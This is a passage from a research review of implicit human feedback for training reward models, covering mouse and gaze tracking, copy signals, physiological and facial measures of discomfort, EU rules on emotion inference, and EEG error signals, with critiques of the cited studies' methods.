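The 64% figure is probably too high because of how the researchers chose the features. They trained a forest on the whole dataset, kept the 50 features it relied on most, and only then began cross-validation, so the test pairs had already influenced which features the model could use. Among many features, a few will match the test answers by chance, and this procedure is more likely to keep them. The forest that used all the features avoids this problem, and it reached 60.7%.

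Out of 695 pairs, the text-only ModernBERT got about 386 right, the forest with all features 422 and the forest with selected features 446. Some of the 24-pair gain from selecting features may be legitimate, since removing useless features often helps a model. To find out how much, the researchers would have to select the features again within each training set. The same problem affects the forests without gaze or without mouse data, and therefore the preferences used for DPO.

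The text-only result of 55% also comes from a language model, while the 64% result comes from a random forest, so the difference may not be due only to the behavioural features. Chang and colleagues do not report results for a random forest with text features alone. ModernBERT provides a closer comparison, since its accuracy rose from 55.5% without the behavioural features to 59.0% with them. With standard errors of 3.5 and 1.9 points, that difference could easily be due to chance.

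It is also unclear how well the method would work for a new user. The paper does not mention separating training and test data by person, and 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks. If one of them usually rested the pointer on the answer they liked, the forest could learn this habit from some of their records and use it on the others. Adding the identity of the five most active workers as a feature did not help, so the forest was probably not just memorising individual tastes. But it could still have learned habits, because these show up in the mouse and gaze features themselves. The paper also calls the 695 pairwise records both tasks and queries. If they are queries, several came from the same conversation and may have been split between the training and test data.

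Part of the mouse signal may come from the act of voting. Workers used the mouse to mark their preference, so the pointer may have crossed or rested on the preferred answer on its way to the button. Some features exclude the time the software estimated workers spent rating answers or typing, but others cover the whole session. A model that used only movements from before the worker reached the rating form would avoid this problem.

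Even a perfect prediction of the workers' choices would add nothing to the choices themselves, so the method is mainly useful when there is no label. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of chatbot users click thumbs up or thumbs down, and mouse movements might reveal something about the rest. But they may not reveal much about how good people thought a single answer was. The forest explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings of individual answers from 1 to 5.

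In the DPO experiment, preferences predicted from mouse data worked better than the workers' own labels, even though the two disagreed on more than a third of the pairs. The mouse data may have helped only by identifying the clearer cases, because the training methods differed. With predicted preferences, the researchers used a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs on which the reward model is confident. The workers' labels had no confidence attached, so every pair had the same weight. The workers had also rated the quality of each answer, so the researchers could have used the difference between the two ratings as a measure of confidence in the label.

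GPT-4.1 mini judged most of the outputs, and the human check was small. Workers rated answers to 30 questions from one model, Llama 3.2 3B, with two workers per answer. Their overall scores were 0.38 points higher after the model was trained with gaze and mouse data. For text-only training, the paper reports a change of −0.41 in one table and −0.05 in another, which lists −0.41 as the result of a separate question about which answer was better. Neither figure shows that text-only training helped, but GPT-4.1 mini gave both versions the same gain on these questions, 0.47. The human check did not include the most successful version, which was trained with mouse data alone.

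Together, the results suggest that mouse movements help predict preferences between long answers, but by less than the headline figure. The benefit also depends on the page layout. Workers had to scroll each answer in its own box, which forced the pointer to follow their reading. In an ordinary chat window, people can scroll the whole conversation with the pointer resting anywhere, and phones usually have no pointer.

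### Slower reading of rejected answers

Chang and colleagues found that people tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. A laboratory study appears to have found the opposite. For OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read pairs of answers to 360 prompts from OASST1, a public collection of conversations with human ratings. Each participant judged answers to 30 prompts and could skip prompts they knew too little about. They read and rated each answer in turn, then chose between the two.

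Participants spent slightly longer per word on the rejected answers. Total reading time, first fixation duration and the number of fixations were all higher, with effect sizes of 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, guessing that the answer with the longer reading time per word was rejected would be right about 58% of the time. The effect sizes were a little larger, at 0.20 to 0.26, for the 107 pairs that the paper classes as unanimous.

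The two findings are compatible because one concerns total reading time and the other concerns time per word. In OASST-ETC, the chosen answers had far more words. Suppose a reader spends 0.50 seconds per word on a chosen answer of 80 words and 0.55 seconds per word on a rejected answer of 40 words. The chosen answer takes 40 seconds in total and the rejected one takes 22, even though each word of the rejected answer takes longer. A developer who used "reading time" without specifying total or per-word time could conclude that readers preferred the answer they rejected.

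Answer length may also explain why people read the rejected answers more slowly. The chosen answers were longer, and people often skim long texts, which lowers the average time per word. The statistical tests compared averages without adjusting for length. Word length does not explain the difference, because people take longer over long words, and these were more common in the chosen answers. Rejected answers may also contain more errors or awkward sentences that make readers stop, but reading times alone cannot show why someone stopped.

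Here too, "chosen" and "rejected" refer to the original dataset's ratings, not to the participants' own choices. The researchers kept these labels because developers would train on them. The study therefore shows that people read answers differently depending on how others had rated them, but not that a person's gaze reveals a preference missing from their own click.

### Gaze predicted from the text

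Few developers have eye-tracking data for the answers they want to score, so some use programs that predict how a typical reader's eyes would move. OASST-ETC allows a rare comparison of real and predicted gaze on the same answers, because the researchers also ran each answer through a program trained on recordings of people reading other texts.

The predictions reproduced only part of the real pattern. Across all pairs, the predicted total reading time was longer for rejected answers, but by 0.12 standard deviations instead of the real 0.20. The predicted first fixation was also longer, while the predicted number of fixations did not differ significantly. In the unanimous pairs, where the real differences were largest, none of the predicted differences was significant.

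A better program might have predicted the missing part of the pattern from the text, so that part did not necessarily come from readers' reactions to the answers. This program had learned from only 800 sentences, none of them written for this kind of task, and it processed each answer without the prompt. It therefore could not detect when an answer missed the point of the question, which is a property of the text that a reader who has seen the question can notice.

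In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used predicted gaze to train a reward model, in a method called GazeReward. A gaze program estimates measures such as the total reading time for each token (a word or part of a word). A small neural network converts these estimates into vectors like those the reward model uses for tokens. The reward model either receives the gaze vectors before the text or adds them to the token vectors. It then learns from pairwise labels in the usual way, while the gaze program stays fixed.

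The researchers compared each model with an otherwise identical one that received no gaze features. With Llama 3 8B as the starting model, all six combinations they tried of gaze features and ways of adding them improved accuracy on both datasets. The best versions gained 6 points on OASST1 and 9 on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark where guessing would score about 50%, accuracy with Llama 3 8B rose from 50.9% to 58.5%. These gains are large, but the reward models were weak without the gaze features.

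Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, extended GazeReward with a finding from the psychology of reading. During a fixation, people also take in nearby text, about 3 to 4 letters to the left and 14 to 15 to the right in English. GazeReward assigns all of a token's predicted reading time to that token. The extension spreads it over the neighbours. Token $i$ receives a share of token $j$'s reading time in proportion to

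$$k_{j \to i} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

During training, the reward model learns two values for the width $\sigma$, one for tokens to the left and one for tokens to the right. The shares add up to 1, so the total reading time stays the same. In all four settings the researchers tried on OASST1, the average width was larger on the right. The most accurate setting was also the most lopsided, with widths of 0.8 tokens to the left and 3.5 to the right.

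These are the best results of each method with Llama 3 8B:

| Method and dataset | Compared with | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GazeReward, OASST1 | Text only | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| GazeReward, HelpSteer2 | Text only | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Extension, OASST1 | GazeReward without spreading | 69.2% | 74.8% |
| Extension, HelpSteer2 | GazeReward without spreading | 59.5% | 62.6% |
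| Extension, UltraFeedback | GazeReward without spreading | 65.7% | 74.2% |

Lee and colleagues report gains as percentages of the starting accuracy, so the increase from 69.2% to 74.8%, which is 5.6 percentage points, appears as 8.06%. In their results, spreading out the predicted gaze is better than leaving it on single tokens, but they do not include a model without gaze, so it is unclear how much of the final accuracy depends on gaze.

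Neither method can reveal what a particular reader felt, because gaze computed from the text contains no information beyond the text itself. Suppose two people read an answer that says a medicine is safe during pregnancy. One trusts it and moves on, while the other doubts it and rereads the sentence three times. Real eye tracking could distinguish them, but the program predicts the same gaze for both because its only input is the answer.

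Accuracy can still rise because real reward models do not use everything in the text. The gaze programs learned from recordings of people reading, so their predictions reflect which words are rare, long or hard to process. GazeReward's reward models had only about 6,000 pairs to learn from. Predicted gaze summarizes the text in a way they might otherwise have needed far more pairs to learn.

GazeReward's gain may also have little to do with reading, because the method adds trainable parameters and, in one version, extra input. In the experiment on response times, even random rankings of preference strength improved accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset. A useful control would shuffle the predicted reading times between words, or replace them with simple properties such as each word's length and frequency. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would not depend on anything specific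 to gaze.

The extension's results suggest that smoothing has a general benefit. When Lee and colleagues used the same width on both sides, accuracy on OASST1 was 74.2%, compared with 74.8% with separate widths, a difference well within the variation between training runs. On HelpSteer2, the reward model learned to spread reading time further to the left, the opposite of how people read English. The researchers suggest that spreading the values makes the model less sensitive to errors in the predicted gaze for single words.

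Predicted human gaze improved results most on UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from a language model. This is strong evidence that predicted gaze can help a reward model without providing any information about how a human annotator reacted.

### Copying an answer and doing nothing

Clicks and copies come from the actual user, so unlike predicted gaze, they can contain information that is not in the text. Search engines have long learned from clicks on results. Chatbots give people fewer links to click, but companies can record other implicit signals, such as when a user copies or shares an answer.

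Most people do nothing most of the time, and this does not mean that they disliked the answer. Someone who asks how to boil an egg may read the answer, put the phone down and boil the egg. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users copy an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act on it.

The inclination to copy also varies with the kind of conversation. Suppose users like 80% of a chatbot's answers to factual questions and 80% of its replies in casual conversation. They copy half of the factual answers they like, to keep them in their notes, but only 5% of the casual replies they like:

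| Invented example | Liked | Copied | Not copied | Liked but not copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 factual answers | 80 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 100 casual replies | 80 | 4 | 96 | 76 |

If a developer treated every answer without a copy as a failure, factual answers would appear ten times as popular as casual replies. In fact, users liked 67% of the factual answers they did not copy and 79% of the casual replies they did not copy. More generally, if a user likes an answer with probability $p$ and is inclined to act with probability $q$, then

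$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

ImplicitRM, the method Wang and colleagues propose, estimates both probabilities from the prompt and the answer. It treats a copied answer as liked and an answer that wasn't copied as partly liked and partly disliked, in the proportions the formula gives. The model then updates its estimates and repeats the process.

The researchers proved that this gives an unbiased training objective, but only if the estimated proportions are correct. Data on copying alone may not be enough to estimate them correctly. If people copy 4% of casual replies, they might like 80% of the replies and copy 5% of the ones they like, or like 5% and copy 80% of those. Both explanations predict the same copying rate, because the chance of a copy is the product $pq$. A developer needs other information to choose between them, such as explicit ratings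 for a sample of the answers or good reasons to expect that people seldom copy casual replies even when they like them.

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on simulated copying data. They converted explicit ratings from three datasets into "liked" and "not liked", then randomly chose which liked answers to mark as copied. They compared methods by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that a model explains. Treating uncopied answers as disliked gave an $R^2$ of 0.12 on HelpSteer, 0.15 on UltraFeedback and 0.55 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety. ImplicitRM reached 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79, higher than every other method they tried. Its advantage over the simple approach was greatest when simulated users rarely copied the answers they liked.

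The experiments used simulated users who copied only answers they liked, as ImplicitRM assumes. A simulated user's chance of acting also depended on the answer's true rating, whereas in the researchers' own example of bias it depends on whether the conversation is factual or casual. The results show that the method can recover preferences when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in real chat logs.

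People copy answers for reasons other than approval. They may paste a doubtful claim into a search engine to check it, send a ridiculous reply to a friend or copy faulty code into a bug report. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that feedback such as a misclick can be misleading, and leave that problem for later work. Deliberate copies of bad answers would be harder to handle than misclicks because they are not random, and people may be more likely to share a mistake when it is more outrageous.

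## Discomfort in the body and the face

Clicks and copied text show what people did with an answer, but not how it made them feel. Someone may pick the better of two answers about a cancer diagnosis and still find the tone of both upsetting. Researchers have tried to detect such feelings from sweat, pulse and facial movements, mostly in people riding in simulated cars or working with robots.

### What discomfort is

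Discomfort is an unpleasant bodily or emotional state that a person would like to reduce or end. Aledhari, Rahouti and colleagues (2023) report in *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of comfort in self-driving cars, that the field has no standard definition of comfort and that some researchers treat it as the absence of discomfort.

Discomfort often accompanies arousal, fear, effort or disagreement, but it is distinct from each. Arousal is bodily activation, which also rises in pleasant states. A reader's heart may race at a job offer as well as at a threat. Fear is a response to danger, and a person can feel uncomfortable without being afraid, for example when a chatbot is too familiar. Effort is the work a task takes, and people often enjoy it, as with hard puzzles. Disagreement is a judgement that something is wrong, which a reader can make calmly.

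A patient may fully agree with an accurate prognosis and still find it painful to read. A chatbot trained to avoid every uneasy reaction might learn to leave out bad news. Discomfort therefore doesn't by itself show that something is bad for a person.

Discomfort does not always increase as physical symptoms worsen. Aledhari and colleagues describe experiments in which people generally felt worse as their motion sickness progressed, but felt relief for a time when nausea began.

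### What the sensors measure

Skin conductance is how easily a small current passes between two electrodes on the skin. It rises when sweat glands become active, which people cannot consciously control. Researchers measure its slow drift over minutes and its brief peaks after an event. The peaks lag behind the event, so in a study of wearable robotic arms, Zhou, Takashita and colleagues (2026), in *SRL Proxemics*, looked for them between one and five seconds after each movement began.

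This delay makes it hard to match a peak to the phrase in a written answer that caused it. Someone who reads 240 words a minute covers four words a second, so the peak may come 4 to 20 words after the phrase, often when the reader is already in the next sentence.

An optical sensor on the finger or wrist detects changes in blood volume, which give the heart rate, the variation in time between beats and the height of each pulse wave. The waves shrink when the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, as it does under threat. Heart rate and its variability take longer to measure than a peak in skin conductance, so they are less suited to brief events.

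Many researchers describe facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System, developed by the psychologist Paul Ekman. The system divides expressions into action units, such as a raised eyebrow or a pulled lip corner. Software can detect these units in video, and a second program may then label the combination "happy" or "afraid", but working out why a lip corner moved is much harder than detecting that it did.

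The timing of facial movements is hard to interpret. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that some movements last less than half a second, and that people may react in anticipation of an event or some time after it.

### From a bodily change to discomfort

Inferring discomfort from a sensor requires three assumptions: discomfort changes the body, the sensor measures that change reliably, and the change in that setting indicates discomfort rather than excitement or effort.

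Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018) tested the first two in *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*. Forty people sat in a simulated self-driving car that approached a slower truck at 100 km/h and braked only nine metres behind it. Each person went through this six times and pressed a hand lever whenever they felt uncomfortable, pressing harder the more uncomfortable they were.

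While passengers were reporting discomfort, their pupils widened, they blinked less and they pushed back into their seats. Their heart rates fell, although the researchers had expected them to rise, possibly because the heart slows briefly when a person prepares to act. A system designed to treat a faster heart rate as a sign of discomfort would have classified these passengers as calmer than before.

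The passengers' skin conductance hardly changed, but the researchers measured it with a commercial wristband, which may have missed a sweat response to the discomfort. Its readings depended on how tightly people wore it and how they moved their hands, and the outer wrist is much less sensitive than the fingers.

The third premise is the hardest to satisfy. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025), a more recent simulator study, points out that skin conductance responds similarly to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and mental workload. Heart activity and pupil size do too.

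A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chatbot answers make a reader uncomfortable, and 70 of those produce a peak in skin conductance. Suppose that 180 of the other 900 also produce one, because the reader was concentrating, amused or shifting in the chair. Of the 250 peaks, only 70 come from discomfort:

$$P(\text{discomfort} \mid \text{peak}) = \frac{70}{70 + 180} = 28\%.$$

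A peak raises the probability of discomfort from 10% to 28%, but most peaks have other causes. The situation in the truck experiment ruled out many other explanations, whereas a reader's reaction to a paragraph has far more possible causes.

### The dispute over reading faces

Fear and concentration look different on the face, at least in posed photographs. Ekman argued that people everywhere express anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise with the same facial movements. Much emotion-recognition software uses these categories.

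*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence and concludes that facial movements alone do not justify confident inferences about emotion. It examines how reliably an emotion produces its supposed expression, how specific the expression is to that emotion, and whether the link generalises across people and cultures. Angry people scowl more often than chance, but in most cases they do something else, so software that relies on scowls will miss anger. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache, which makes the software report anger that is not there.

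Other psychologists think the problem lies with the six categories, which capture only some of the information in faces. *Mapping the Passions* (Cowen, Sauter and colleagues, 2019) argues that expressions convey more than twenty kinds of emotion, which blend into one another. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) later used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. Their paper, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, reports that particular expressions tend to go with particular occasions, such as weddings or fireworks, in every region they studied.

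This is good evidence that expressions are not random, but it does not settle the main question of whether an expression shows what a person feels. The software had learned its labels from people's judgements of faces, and nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. Smiles may be common at weddings everywhere, but that does not show that a particular guest is happy. The two sides agree that context matters. A developer who wants to know what one reader felt about one sentence needs the kind of inference that has the weakest evidence.

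The study by van Elburg and colleagues shows that such an inference can fail badly. Thirty-two people rode in a simulator on a moving platform, where the automated driving style was either calm or more aggressive. On some rides, a pedestrian crossed in front of the car. The riders turned a knob to rate their comfort from 0 to 10. Their ratings dropped during cornering and braking, and dropped more with the aggressive style.

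The software could analyse 24 of the faces. Fifteen showed no detectable reaction to the critical event. Of the other nine, eight showed an expression the software labelled "happy" and four showed surprise, with some showing both. Fear was never the dominant expression. The riders may have smiled from relief, amusement or embarrassment, but a system that took smiles as approval would have learned to repeat the manoeuvre.

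Faces may still be useful for detecting discomfort. *Persona-PhysioSync AV*, a paper on adapting self-driving cars to their passengers, cites a 2020 study by Beggiato, Rauh and Krems, which concluded that facial action units can contribute to detecting discomfort in automated driving. The two findings are compatible because someone may press their lips together or stare in a tense moment, and a program trained on such movements could learn to recognise discomfort without ever labelling a face "afraid".

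People's faces can also stay blank when they say they feel strongly. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 people one of three videos of humans abusing a robot and recorded their faces by webcam. Viewers of a two-legged robot and of a more human-like one reported about the same anger, with averages of 4.19 and 4.12. But software counted an average of 0.42 brief angry expressions per viewer for the two-legged robot and only 0.06 for the human-like one. The researchers did not measure guilt from faces because it has no uniform expression.

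### Systems that learned from pulses and faces

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups used bodily reactions to train AI systems. These experiments are still some of the clearest demonstrations that such training can work.

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used the pulse as an early warning of danger. They recorded four drivers for about 20 minutes each as they steered a simulated car through a maze. The height of the pulse wave tended to fall as drivers approached obstacles, in one example before the car hit a wall. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this height, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view through the windscreen. A separate system then learned to drive by reinforcement learning, with the reward

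$$\hat{r} = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\tilde{r}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, such as going fast, $\tilde{r}$ is the predicted height of the pulse wave, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the task. Suppose speeding past a wall has a task reward of 0.8 and a predicted pulse of 0.2, while driving slowly in the open has a task reward of 0.4 and a predicted pulse of 0.9. If only the task counts, speeding scores higher. With $\lambda = 0.25$, driving slowly scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.35.

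The researchers tried three tasks: driving fast, getting far from the start and reaching a goal. In all three, the car learned faster and went longer without crashing with a suitable mix of the two rewards than with the task reward alone. When the pulse reward had too much weight, the car stayed safe by barely moving. A system that only minimises signs of stress can succeed by doing nothing useful, and a chatbot trained in the same way might become bland.

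It is less clear that the pulse itself caused the improvement. The main results used a network trained on the driver whose pulse was the hardest of the four to predict. The network's typical error was 0.189, compared with 0.339 for random guesses. If those guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.18, slightly better than the network's. McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the other drivers' networks, which were more accurate.

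They also tested whether the network had just learned to measure the distance to the wall. On the speed task, the pulse-based reward worked better than a formula based on that distance. This rules out that simple explanation, but a network trained on shuffled pulse data would have been a stronger control.

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used facial expressions to improve a program that draws sketches. In a pilot with seven people, ratings of the sketches rose with smiles and fell with frowns (correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 in size). They then recorded 28 people's expressions by webcam as they looked at 334 sketches, and trained the program to draw sketches that it predicted would make people smile more and frown less.

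New viewers preferred the retrained program's sketches to the original's in 2,843 of 4,613 comparisons (about 62%). This is stronger evidence than a rise in smiling would have been, because the viewers stated their preferences separately. But the researchers did not train another version on ratings or clicks from the same 28 people, so the experiment does not show that facial expressions provided any information that clicks would not have.

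The recordings also contained many misleading smiles. People smiled at the idea of an AI that draws, at their own faces on the screen, and in one case at a scribble. They also showed more signs of sadness as they saw more sketches. A program that didn't correct for this could rate later sketches as worse when the viewer was only getting tired.

EMPATHIC, the system that Cui and colleagues built, does not use emotion labels. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid them in proportion to the taxi's score, so they would want it to do well. Participants were told that their reactions were being recorded, but not that a system would learn from them.

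Six of the researchers first watched the faces themselves, with the objects on the map disguised, and tried to rank the three events from best to worst. On average they ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and only one of the six did clearly better than chance. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the points from head and facial movements shortly before and after each event. They gave it no information about what the taxi was doing, so that it could work on other tasks.

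In a live test, ten new people watched a taxi that updated its behaviour from their faces. The taxi earned more than a randomly acting one with nine of them, and with seven it ended up favouring a correct account of what to seek and avoid. The network also helped to rank a robot's attempts at sorting cans when the researchers averaged the reactions of several people who had supplied training data.

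The viewers' earnings depended on the taxi, so the researchers had good reason to think that a grimace after a crash was about the crash. They also chose a setting in which the viewers had nothing else to look at. Someone using a chatbot at work may grimace at an email, a colleague or the chatbot's answer, and there is no known score from which a system could learn to tell these apart.

People also change their expressions when they believe an AI system is learning from them. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, asked 561 visitors to a science museum to train a computer player of a Mario game by pressing keys for good and bad moves. They told some visitors that their expressions would train it too, though in fact only the key presses did. These visitors tended to exaggerate their expressions, which made it easier for software to predict their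 key presses. But a deliberate grimace is explicit feedback, just as a key press is, so if annotators know what the camera is for, the extra accuracy may come from turning an implicit signal into an explicit one.

Later work has not resolved these difficulties. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a car that learns how to balance speed, smoothness and motion sickness from a passenger's "emotion score". Given two trips, the method assumes that the passenger prefers the one with the higher average score, and learns from that assumed preference. The average score improved in seven of nine scenarios.

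All three passengers in the tests were simulated, and their scores came from formulas. For one, the emotion score was the car's speed. The experiment shows that the controller can use a valid score, but it assumes that a sensor can provide one. The riders who smiled when their comfort ratings dropped are a reason to doubt that assumption.

### When people report how they feel

A sensor would be most useful for detecting discomfort that people cannot or will not report. To find such cases, researchers have to compare bodily signals with self-reports and explain any difference.

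Zhou and colleagues studied 18 people who each wore two robotic arms on their back. A hidden operator moved the arms, which handed the wearer objects and helped with sorting. In one condition the arms followed a fixed script, and in the other they followed rules the wearer had written, such as pausing before coming close to the face.

Skin conductance peaks were largest when an arm approached the body. During these approaches, the median standardised response was 0.85 under the script and 0.25 under the wearer's own rules. The conditions did not differ reliably when the arm was handing over an object, holding something steady or withdrawing. Wearers also reported more trust and a greater sense of safety under their own rules. The smaller response may partly reflect less surprise, since wearers who had written the rules knew what was coming.

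Nobody pressed the stop button on the table. If the button had been the only form of feedback, the researchers might have concluded that every approach was acceptable. But several wearers said in interviews that some approaches had felt "too close" or "a bit scary", though not dangerous enough to stop. Seventeen of the 18 also said the arms should stay away from the head and face. The skin response showed when the discomfort occurred, but people readily described it when asked.

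Bodily changes and self-reports matched less well in an experiment with a furry robot. In *Haptically Experienced Animacy Facilitates Emotion Regulation*, Vyas, Guta and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to hold and stroke the robot while it lay still, "breathed", or breathed with a simulated heartbeat. Compared with the still robot, both moving versions lowered the average heart rate by about one beat per minute, and people rated their feelings as more pleasant. Reported anxiety fell clearly only with the version that breathed without a heartbeat. Neither skin conductance nor self-rated arousal differed reliably between the three versions.

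Of 13 people who preferred the heartbeat, seven had a lower heart rate with it than with breathing alone, four had a higher one and two showed no difference. Eight of the 13 reported the same anxiety with both. The heartbeat may have affected these people's bodies without their noticing. But the researchers averaged heart rates over three rounds and collected the ratings for the robot only in the last, so the two measures did not cover the same period. A difference as small as a beat or two could also have many causes.

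One participant's heart rate and skin conductance were markedly higher when the robot lay still than when it moved. The participant reported that its stillness had reminded them of the death of a pet. Without that self-report, researchers might have mistaken the readings for dislike of the still version.

The truck experiment could have tested unreported discomfort better, because passengers did not press the lever in 32 of the 240 approaches. They may have felt fine, or they may have been uneasy without reporting it. Beggiato and colleagues analysed only the approaches in which passengers pressed the lever, so their results don't show which is true.

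Many studies by design treat what people report as the ground truth for discomfort. *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset on trust and comfort in automated driving, includes heart rate and a continuous discomfort rating from a hand lever, and uses the rating as the ground truth. A model trained on such data learns to predict what people report. When someone's physical signals differ from their rating, a prediction that matches the signals counts as an error, even if the signals were the more accurate measure of discomfort.

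These comparisons show that people often do not volunteer a feeling, particularly when the only way to express it is a drastic step such as stopping a machine. None of them shows that a sensor uncovered discomfort that people would have concealed. To show that, researchers would need a third measure, such as whether passengers who reported no unease but had a strong bodily response later avoided the car.

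### Bodily reactions to chatbot answers

Few studies have examined how people's bodies react to chatbot answers, and the results from cars and robots may not carry over. A truck four metres ahead is a stronger stimulus than a condescending sentence. The robot arms produced the clearest skin responses when they approached the body, and text has no equivalent. Reading also takes effort, which affects some of the same signals.

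A useful experiment would record people as they read answers that differ in tone but have the same content and length. Readers would rate their discomfort privately after each answer and choose between the answers. Researchers could then check whether adding the recordings to the text, choices and ratings improved predictions of a later choice, such as which chatbot the person used the following week. Without the ratings, the recordings might improve predictions only by capturing discomfort that readers would have reported if asked.

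### The European ban on inferring emotions at work

Cui and colleagues warned in 2020 that companies could record people's reactions without consent to infer their beliefs or influence their behaviour. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts some such uses. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Lawmakers cited the unequal power between employers and workers. They also cited the technology's limited reliability, specificity and generalisability, which are the main criticisms in the review by Barrett and colleagues.

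The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as facial movements, voice and pulse. It makes an exception for systems used for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count pain and fatigue as emotions, so an employer may use a system that detects when a pilot is falling asleep. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the safety exception narrowly and does not extend it to general monitoring of stress at work. It also places the analysis of written text outside the ban, because a text's content is not biometric data.

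A company in the EU that used a webcam to infer how satisfied its paid annotators were with each answer would probably break the law, because the annotators are at work when they compare answers and the Act lists "satisfaction" as an emotion. Hiring them as contractors probably would not avoid the ban, since under the guidelines "workplace" includes online work and self-employed people. Getting their consent would not avoid it either, because the Act makes no exception for consent.

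Other cases are less clear. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which should protect most university experiments with volunteers, but a company collecting training data for a commercial chatbot has a weaker claim to it. A developer might also feed raw skin conductance into a reward model without labelling it as an emotion. Whether that counts as inferring emotions may depend on what the system is meant to detect. The same question arises about using response times to estimate the strength of a preference.

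The ban does not apply to people who use a chatbot at home. In that setting, the Act treats emotion recognition as a high-risk use and requires companies to tell people about it. A company collecting preference data may therefore face fewer restrictions on reading its customers' faces than on reading those of its paid annotators, although it may still ask the annotators whether an answer made them uneasy.

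## Brain responses to errors and to preferred outputs

When people see a mistake, their brains respond within a fraction of a second, and electrodes on the scalp can detect the response. This error-related potential is more specific to errors than a faster pulse or a frown, and researchers have used it to train game-playing programs and simulated robots. But because it is a response to errors, it misses the many preferences that have nothing to do with them.

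### Noticing a mistake and disliking an outcome

Noticing a mistake means seeing that something departs from what one expected or believes to be correct, while disliking an outcome means wishing it had been different. Either can happen without the other. A chess player who sees an opponent blunder notices a mistake and is delighted, and a patient may dislike an accurate diagnosis without finding any error in it. A preference can also exist without either reaction. Someone who prefers the shorter of two correct answers may find no mistake in the longer one and not mind reading it.

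People also respond only to errors they notice. If a chatbot invents a court case and the reader believes it, neither a brain recording nor the reader's click will reveal the error.

The brain may not clearly separate mistakes from bad outcomes. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments on monkeys in which part of the anterior cingulate, a region towards the front of the brain, responded both when the animals made errors and when an expected reward did not arrive. A similar response in a person watching a robot might reflect disappointment as much as the detection of a mistake.

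### Recording brain activity through the skull

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the electrical activity of brain cells. It can follow changes over milliseconds, so researchers can link a response to a single action by a robot. But the signal is weak, and blinks, muscle movements and badly placed electrodes disturb it. Xu and colleagues therefore averaged many responses to correct actions and many to incorrect ones to find the typical shape of each type of response, then used these shapes to help classify single responses.

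Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures blood flow instead. A headband shines infrared light through the forehead and detects how much comes back. Oxygenated and deoxygenated blood absorb the light differently, so the measurements show changes in the blood supply to the front of the brain. According to *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), fNIRS tolerates movement better than EEG and locates activity more precisely. Its main drawback is a delay of five to seven seconds, which makes matching a response to a particular phrase even harder than with skin conductance.

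### From a brain signal to a reward

A decoder is a program that estimates from a brain recording whether the person has just seen an error. To train one, researchers record people's brain activity while they watch a system, then label the short segment of the recording that follows each action "error" or "no error". The labels usually come from the researchers' own definition of a correct action, not from the viewers' opinions. The trained decoder assigns each new segment a probability of error $p$.

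Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, turn this probability into a reward with the formula

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha(0.5 - p).$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary task reward and $\alpha$ is the weight on the brain signal. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the robot loses 0.12 points for an action to which the decoder assigns a 90% probability of error, and gains 0.09 points if the probability is 20%. A probability of 50% leaves the reward unchanged.

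This kind of feedback is most useful when the task reward is sparse, meaning the system rarely earns points, such as only when it reaches a goal. A robot arm that moves at random may never reach the goal and so have no reward to learn from, but the brain signal provides a hint after every action.

### Games and simulated robots

Xu and colleagues had five people watch a program play three simple games on a grid, with one move every 1.5 seconds. In the hardest, the program had to navigate a maze. The decoder's area under the ROC curve was 0.77 to 0.89, depending on the game, where 0.5 is chance.

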